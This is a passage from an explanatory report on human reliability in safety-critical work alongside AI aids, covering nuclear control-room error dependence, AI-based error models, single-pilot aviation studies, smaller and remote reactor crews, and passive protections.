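| **Low** | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| **Moderate** | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
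| **High** | 0.51 | 1 in 200 |
| **Complete** | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The students in the joystick experiment missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to report, compared with 3% of the same events without an aid. That puts them between moderate and high dependence. Nobody has established where a licensed crew would fall on this scale.

Valiaveedu argues that engineers should treat AI as a dependent failure mode from the start, because they can't judge a model separately from the data that drives it. The same reasoning applies to live data when the AI and the panel share sensors. Frazer Nash describes a similar problem in digital control rooms, where one failure can affect both the instruments and the prompts that direct operators to a procedure. The review found no literature on how to estimate the dependence that digital systems create between operators' actions.

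Even an operator who ignores the AI completely may not fail independently of it, because unusual events are hard for both. Under the NRC's base values, a crew fails about 23% of the time in an unfamiliar and rarely practised situation, compared with 2.2% otherwise. Suppose 1 emergency in 20 is of this kind, and the AI is wrong in 1 in 5 of those and 1 in 1,000 of the others. On average, the AI is wrong about 1% of the time and the crew fails about 3% of the time. Multiplying those averages suggests that both fail in 1 emergency in 2,800, but the true figure is about 1 in 430, with almost all the joint failures occurring in the unusual events.

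Adelard's advice on monitoring makes this overlap more likely. Conventional software usually can't do the AI's job, so when a monitor detects a problem with the AI, the system will probably hand over to a person. That person then takes over in the conditions the AI couldn't handle. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data, so the handover may not happen.

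Plants might also want credit for an AI that catches the crew's mistakes. The NRC's guidance on crediting such recovery is strict: "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors". The crew must have a cue that something is wrong, someone must be responsible for watching for it, and enough time must remain to correct the error. An AI filter that hides an alarm also removes the cue. Credit would be much easier to justify for an AI that detected the fault through a separate sensor.

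Dependence between errors can extend beyond one control room. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that an AI system used at several reactor sites could cause a common failure across them. Risk analysts normally have little reason to expect crews hundreds of miles apart to make the same mistake in the same month, but they would have reason to if the crews relied on a shared model that received a flawed update.

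### New models, little data

Several groups are using AI to estimate human error. Xiao and colleagues' control-room assistant, described earlier, updates the operator's error probability as an event unfolds. One part uses a language model to apply the NRC's data to the current situation. Another simulates the operator's memory and attention with ACT-R, an established computer model of human thinking. Xiao and colleagues report that, in tests on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, the assistant could predict when the interface would overload the operator and hold back unsafe recommendations.

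Those abilities are useful, but they don't show that the calculated probabilities are right. That would require comparing the probabilities with the errors of licensed crews who were using the assistant. The calculation is also partly circular, because it applies figures from people without an AI adviser to an operator who is reading the AI's advice.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) proposes simulating a whole team of operators with several language models. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) takes an event-based approach to the risks that arise when screens and procedures interact. Simulated crews could work through thousands of rare accidents cheaply, but a language model may not tire, hesitate or defer to a machine as a person does. Its errors are therefore evidence about human error only if they match those of real crews.

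Data are scarcest for the newest reactors, whose designers plan the most automation. In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) searched for studies of human error in microreactors (very small reactors) published from 2020 to 2025. They found eight that quantified it in any way. Two only sorted failures into classes such as "unlikely", and three took accident rates from transport databases. Only one applied a formal human reliability method, SPAR-H, and it used the method's starting values without adjusting them for working conditions.

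Radziszewski and Sakurahara also tried to work out how uncertain estimates like the NRC's are. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it as data arrive. Where they had no data for a weight, the range stayed at 1 to 5. In their three test cases, the high estimate of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the low one. They put the ratio at 5 to 10 where a condition had fewer than three data points.

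The method was run on 21 rows of invented data, shaped to resemble the NRC's database, and is now being applied to the real database. The true uncertainty could be larger than calculated, because some of the NRC's weights go as high as 50, well above the calculation's limit of 5. The calculation also takes the analyst's description of the situation as given, but for a crew with a wrong AI diagnosis, the choice of description alone can change the result thirteenfold.

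Existing programmes could provide better data. The NRC collects results from operators' simulator training in a database called SACADA, with performance rated as satisfactory, unsatisfactory or deviating from the training objectives. The agency counts the unsatisfactory results as errors and intends to keep adding them to the data behind its method. The Korean simulator recordings and the Halden experiments could also provide data. To be useful for predicting errors in work with AI, the records would also need to show what the AI advised, whether that advice was right, and what the crew had concluded before seeing it.

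The number of sessions need not be large. Simulators can't confirm very small failure rates, but the chance that a crew fails after wrong advice is probably much higher, and high rates are easier to measure. If 30 crews each received one wrong diagnosis and 3 of them failed to recover, the true failure rate would probably lie between 2% and 27%. If 15 failed, it would probably lie between 31% and 69%. Even from such a rough result, an analyst could judge whether 0.12 or 0.52 was closer to the true rate.

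## Can AI justify smaller crews or remote control rooms?

The crews in those calculations were at full strength. Some reactor designers and aircraft manufacturers hope that automation, including AI, will let companies employ fewer operators or move them to a distant control room. AI could do some of the work of the operators who leave. But a smaller crew is less able to cope when the AI is wrong, so the safety case must include some other protection to compensate.

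### What companies would save and what crews would lose

US rules for existing reactors require a plant with one reactor to have at least four licensed operators on shift while it is running. Covering nights, training and holidays takes five or six crews, or 20 to 24 people. A 1,000-megawatt plant can spread their cost over a lot of electricity, but a 5-megawatt microreactor with the same crews would have 200 times as many operators per megawatt. According to Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, a single control centre will run many of the planned small reactors remotely for efficiency.

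When a flight is too long for two pilots, the airline adds a third or fourth so that they can take turns sleeping. If one pilot could fly alone during cruise, two might be enough, which would save the airline money.

A smaller crew has fewer people to check each other's work, share the workload, cover for a colleague who is ill or sleepy, and take over when automation fails. The NRC's weights give a rough idea of how much cross-checking and sharing the workload reduce the chance of failure. If the well-rested crew in the earlier example stops checking its work, its chance of failure rises from 2.2% to 3.9%. If the person diagnosing the fault also has to handle a demanding second task, it rises to 32%.

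These weights are only a guide, because the NRC did not derive them for operators working alone. They suggest that losing help with the workload does more harm than losing the cross-check. This supports using AI to take over routine work, provided that the operator doesn't spend the time saved checking the AI.

### One pilot awake during cruise

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on two proposals. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot flies alone for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on all commercial jets, and on other commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats.

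*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared the cruise proposal with normal two-pilot flying in 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to an engine failure. One difficulty was sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have only 15 to 30 seconds to act before lack of oxygen disables them. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

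The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for two to two and a half hours. Healthy pilots go, on average, a little over two hours between toilet breaks, so some would have to hand the controls to a colleague who had just woken up.

If a lone pilot became incapacitated, something would have to detect it about as quickly as a second pilot would. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is slower, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Zon and Roelen also found no full substitute for the second pilot's cross-checks.

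They expected no financial benefit from the proposal unless regulators also let pilots work longer duties, and they saw no sign of that. ECA, the European pilots' association, argues that longer duties are the aim. If so, the saving would come from keeping the same two pilots on duty for longer, which could cancel the benefit of the extra sleep.

### What happened in the simulators

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit to rest and the first officer flew alone. In one, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon. In the other, a hydraulic system failed over the North Atlantic, and a second failed as the captain sat down again. The procedure barred returning captains from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia.

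In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose a new destination without waiting for the captain, and the crews later changed four of those decisions. One first officer had picked Lisbon, overlooking that strong winds had closed the airport. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a warning sounded. Two rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure 10 out of 10, and two others rated it 0.

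The captains clearly helped to correct mistakes. But no crew flew the same events with both pilots at the controls throughout, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes happened because a pilot was alone. The experiment may also have made the captains' return look too easy, because they had been waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping. Six of the nine broke the 15-minute rule in the hydraulic scenario, some by helping with landing calculations. A safety case therefore shouldn't assume that a captain who has just woken up will sit and watch during an emergency.

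Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, let the resting pilots sleep. Five crews arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator at 3 a.m. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer early, and a simulated engine fire started about three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire about 40 minutes after a completed rest period.

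The two groups took about the same time to respond, but with three crews in one group and two in the other, only a very large difference would have been detectable. One of the three first officers who had just woken up felt unfit to help, so the captain dealt with the fire alone. Pilots also reported more fatigue and boredom while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep, according to Zon and Roelen.

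### One pilot for the whole flight

In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) examined several ways to replace the second pilot. A trained flight attendant could act as a backup but would struggle to stay proficient. Assigning a ground operator to each flight would not reduce the number of staff needed. Having one operator watch several flights would, but that operator would depend on a secure radio link and might suddenly have to understand an emergency after hours with little to do.

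In an aircraft with one pilot, automation would have to detect the pilot's incapacitation almost instantly during take-off or landing, then fly to a suitable airport and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that such an aircraft would in practice have to be capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. Bainbridge warned about this division of work in 1983, and a single pilot would have no colleague to help.

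They also cite US accident data from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These figures can't give a reliable death rate, because accident records may leave out single-pilot flights that ended safely. But they show how well a second pilot works as a backup.

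### Manufacturers, unions and regulators in 2026

Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault Aviation had proposed a single pilot only for cruise, and EASA was considering limited operations as early as 2027, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Airbus has long favoured smaller crews. It introduced the first wide-body airliner with a two-pilot cockpit in the 1980s, Dubois notes in *With A Focus On Sleep, Europe Advances Toward Single-Pilot Operations*. Airlines removed the flight engineer from most cockpits without making flying more dangerous, which supports the manufacturers' case, but that change still left two people who could check each other.

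In a 2022 presentation, Airbus responded to the safety concerns by proposing to design aircraft that manage pilot incapacitation, reduce workload and cope better with faults. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say manufacturers gave no details of how they would do this. The research shows that today's cockpits are not ready for a single pilot, but it can't rule out a future design that is.

EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for the cruise proposal with current cockpits. It wants manufacturers to prove new technology, such as alertness monitoring, on two-pilot flights first, which is sensible because the second pilot is still there if the technology fails. The decision effectively stopped regulatory progress towards smaller airline crews, according to afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

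AI may still enter the two-pilot cockpit. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards specific AI requirements for different areas of aviation. Transport unions want a permanent minimum of two pilots at every stage of every flight, and ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* describes smaller crews as "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Supporters and opponents of smaller crews both have a financial interest, but the evidence so far favours the unions.

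In the US, the FAA has moved towards larger crews for some business jets. In September 2026 it ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation 500-series jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) also mentions fatal accidents. The decision has little bearing on AI, but it shows a weakness in approving smaller crews subject to conditions, which protect people only if operators follow them.

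### Reactors that need no operator action

In 2026 the NRC finalised 10 CFR Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that the rules distinguish plants whose operators must act to limit an accident from "self-reliant" plants, which can limit one without them. Both types still need good human-factors design wherever people support safety. The NRC examines a design more closely if it relies on people for safety or uses new staffing arrangements.

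Under the version that the NRC proposed in 2024, a self-reliant plant would have to stay within radiation limits without human action and have safety features that plausible human errors could not disable. Its operators would hold a general licence, so they would not apply to the NRC individually or sit its exam. Their employer would train and test them under an NRC-approved programme. They would still monitor the plant and would have to be able to shut down the reactor and send for help. Operators of other advanced plants would still need individual licences.

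The rule is too new for anyone to have built a plant under it. Morrow and Hughes Green report that the NRC is also developing Part 57, for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have limited consequences.

The argument for lighter licences is that an exam on emergency actions adds little safety if the plant never needs those actions. For such a plant, the operator's chance of failure, *p*ₕ, drops out of the risk equation, so fatigue, illness and excessive trust in an AI aid matter much less.

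But operators can make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island, the crew worried about too much water and cut back the flow from emergency pumps that had started automatically. A self-reliant plant must physically prevent that kind of mistake, especially if its operators have less training. The claim that nobody needs to act also covers only the accidents that analysts considered, and it depends on maintenance staff having left the safety equipment in working order.

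Operators who run several reactors from a distance may act on the wrong one, and they can't hear or feel a machine vibrating. Morrow and Hughes Green also warn that teams in different places may hesitate or work against each other if their responsibilities are unclear.

### What the Purdue test controlled

In the Purdue University experiment, a team in Idaho Falls sent instructions to move one auxiliary control rod in the PUR-1 research reactor in Indiana, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). The signals ran through supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud system in Virginia. The team first used an automatic control loop, then added an AI model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions.

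The system smoothed out small changes in the reactor's power without anyone at Purdue moving the rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could overrule the remote commands at all times.

The test did not show that the reactor could run with fewer people. US rules normally require a licensed operator at the controls of any operating reactor. The laboratory does not describe any emergency or loss of the data link. PUR-1 runs at only about 10 kilowatts, so it produces very little heat after shutdown. A commercial reactor produces thousands of times more, and a remote crew would have to ensure that this heat was removed even if the link failed.

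### A power station with nobody on site

Energy companies have run some sites remotely for decades. Norway's Oseberg H oil platform, which opened in 2018, has no living quarters, and its owner planned only one or two maintenance visits a year. Remote operation has a clear safety benefit there, because there would usually be nobody on board during a fire or explosion.

The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri shows how remote operation of an unstaffed plant can fail. The plant pumped water to a mountaintop reservoir at night and later released it to generate electricity. It had run since 1963 without a breach. In the early hours of 14 December 2005, operators were controlling it remotely, with nobody on site.

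The pipes that held the water-level sensors had come loose, so the sensors read too low and the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Backup sensors should have stopped the pumps, but staff had set those sensors higher than the lowest part of the wall. Water poured over the wall, which collapsed, and more than a billion gallons rushed down the mountain. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, whose family of five survived.

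Staff at the site had seen water spilling over the wall in September and knew by October that the sensor pipes were loose. The company adjusted the control system but put off the repair. One person on the night shift might have noticed the overflow, though it was dark and the reservoir was large. An AI monitor using the same sensors would probably have detected no problem. The company later rebuilt the reservoir with an overflow channel, which can release excess water without a sensor or an operator.

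### Three ways to make a smaller crew defensible

The overflow channel is a passive protection, meaning that it works by gravity and needs no command. A plant can also give its operators more time, or test the smaller crew in a simulator before a regulator approves it.

| Remedy | Human limits it removes | Human limits it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive or independent protection** | Slow, sleeping, ill or absent operators, in the accidents it covers | People who disable it or maintain it badly; accidents the designers missed |
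| **More time before anyone must act** | Rushing, grogginess after waking, sudden illness if a replacement can arrive | A wrong diagnosis that nobody questions; lost skill |
| **Full-crew simulator tests before approval** | Overload and unclear roles, if designers fix what the tests reveal | Fatigue, illness and skill loss in later years; rare errors |

Passive or independent protection can do the most to offset a smaller crew. In the earlier feedwater example, the core overheats about once in 45,000 years if the crew fails 2.2% of the time. If a staff cut raised the crew's failure rate tenfold, to 22%, the core would overheat about once in 4,500 years. Adding an independent cooling system that fails 1 time in 100 would reduce this to about once in 450,000 years.

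That result depends on the crew not disabling the system. If crews that got the emergency wrong also disabled the system in 5% of those cases, the figure would worsen to about once in 76,000 years. That would still be better than the original plant, but most of the gain would be lost. An AI safety monitor that uses the same sensors as the crew would not be independent either.

More time helps a crew that is tired or too small. In the NRC's feed-and-bleed example, operators have about 20 minutes. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactors, including the two operating at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, to cool themselves for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside power. That gives a company time to bring in rested operators and outside experts, which makes remote operation easier to justify.

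Extra time helps much less if the same people keep looking at the same wrong reading, as they did at Texas City. The rules for a smaller crew should therefore specify when to call in someone who has not seen the first diagnosis. In an aircraft, some emergencies allow only seconds to respond, and the crew cannot bring in another pilot.

Simulator tests can show whether a smaller crew has too much to do. In 2021 the NRC approved a plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors, designed by the US company NuScale, from one control room. The approval rested partly on simulator tests with trained crews and partly on the reactors' passive cooling. No such plant is operating yet, so it is still unknown how reliable these crews would be in practice.

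Tests of this kind are poor at proving that a smaller crew is as safe as a full one. Suppose the full crew fails in 5% of difficult emergencies and the smaller crew in 10%. Researchers would need about 430 runs with each crew to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. EASA's largest simulator experiment had 18 runs in total. A plant is therefore better off using the tests to find weaknesses and basing most of its safety claim on passive protection.

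The tests should include night shifts, failures of the AI aid, a lost data link and an operator who falls ill partway through.
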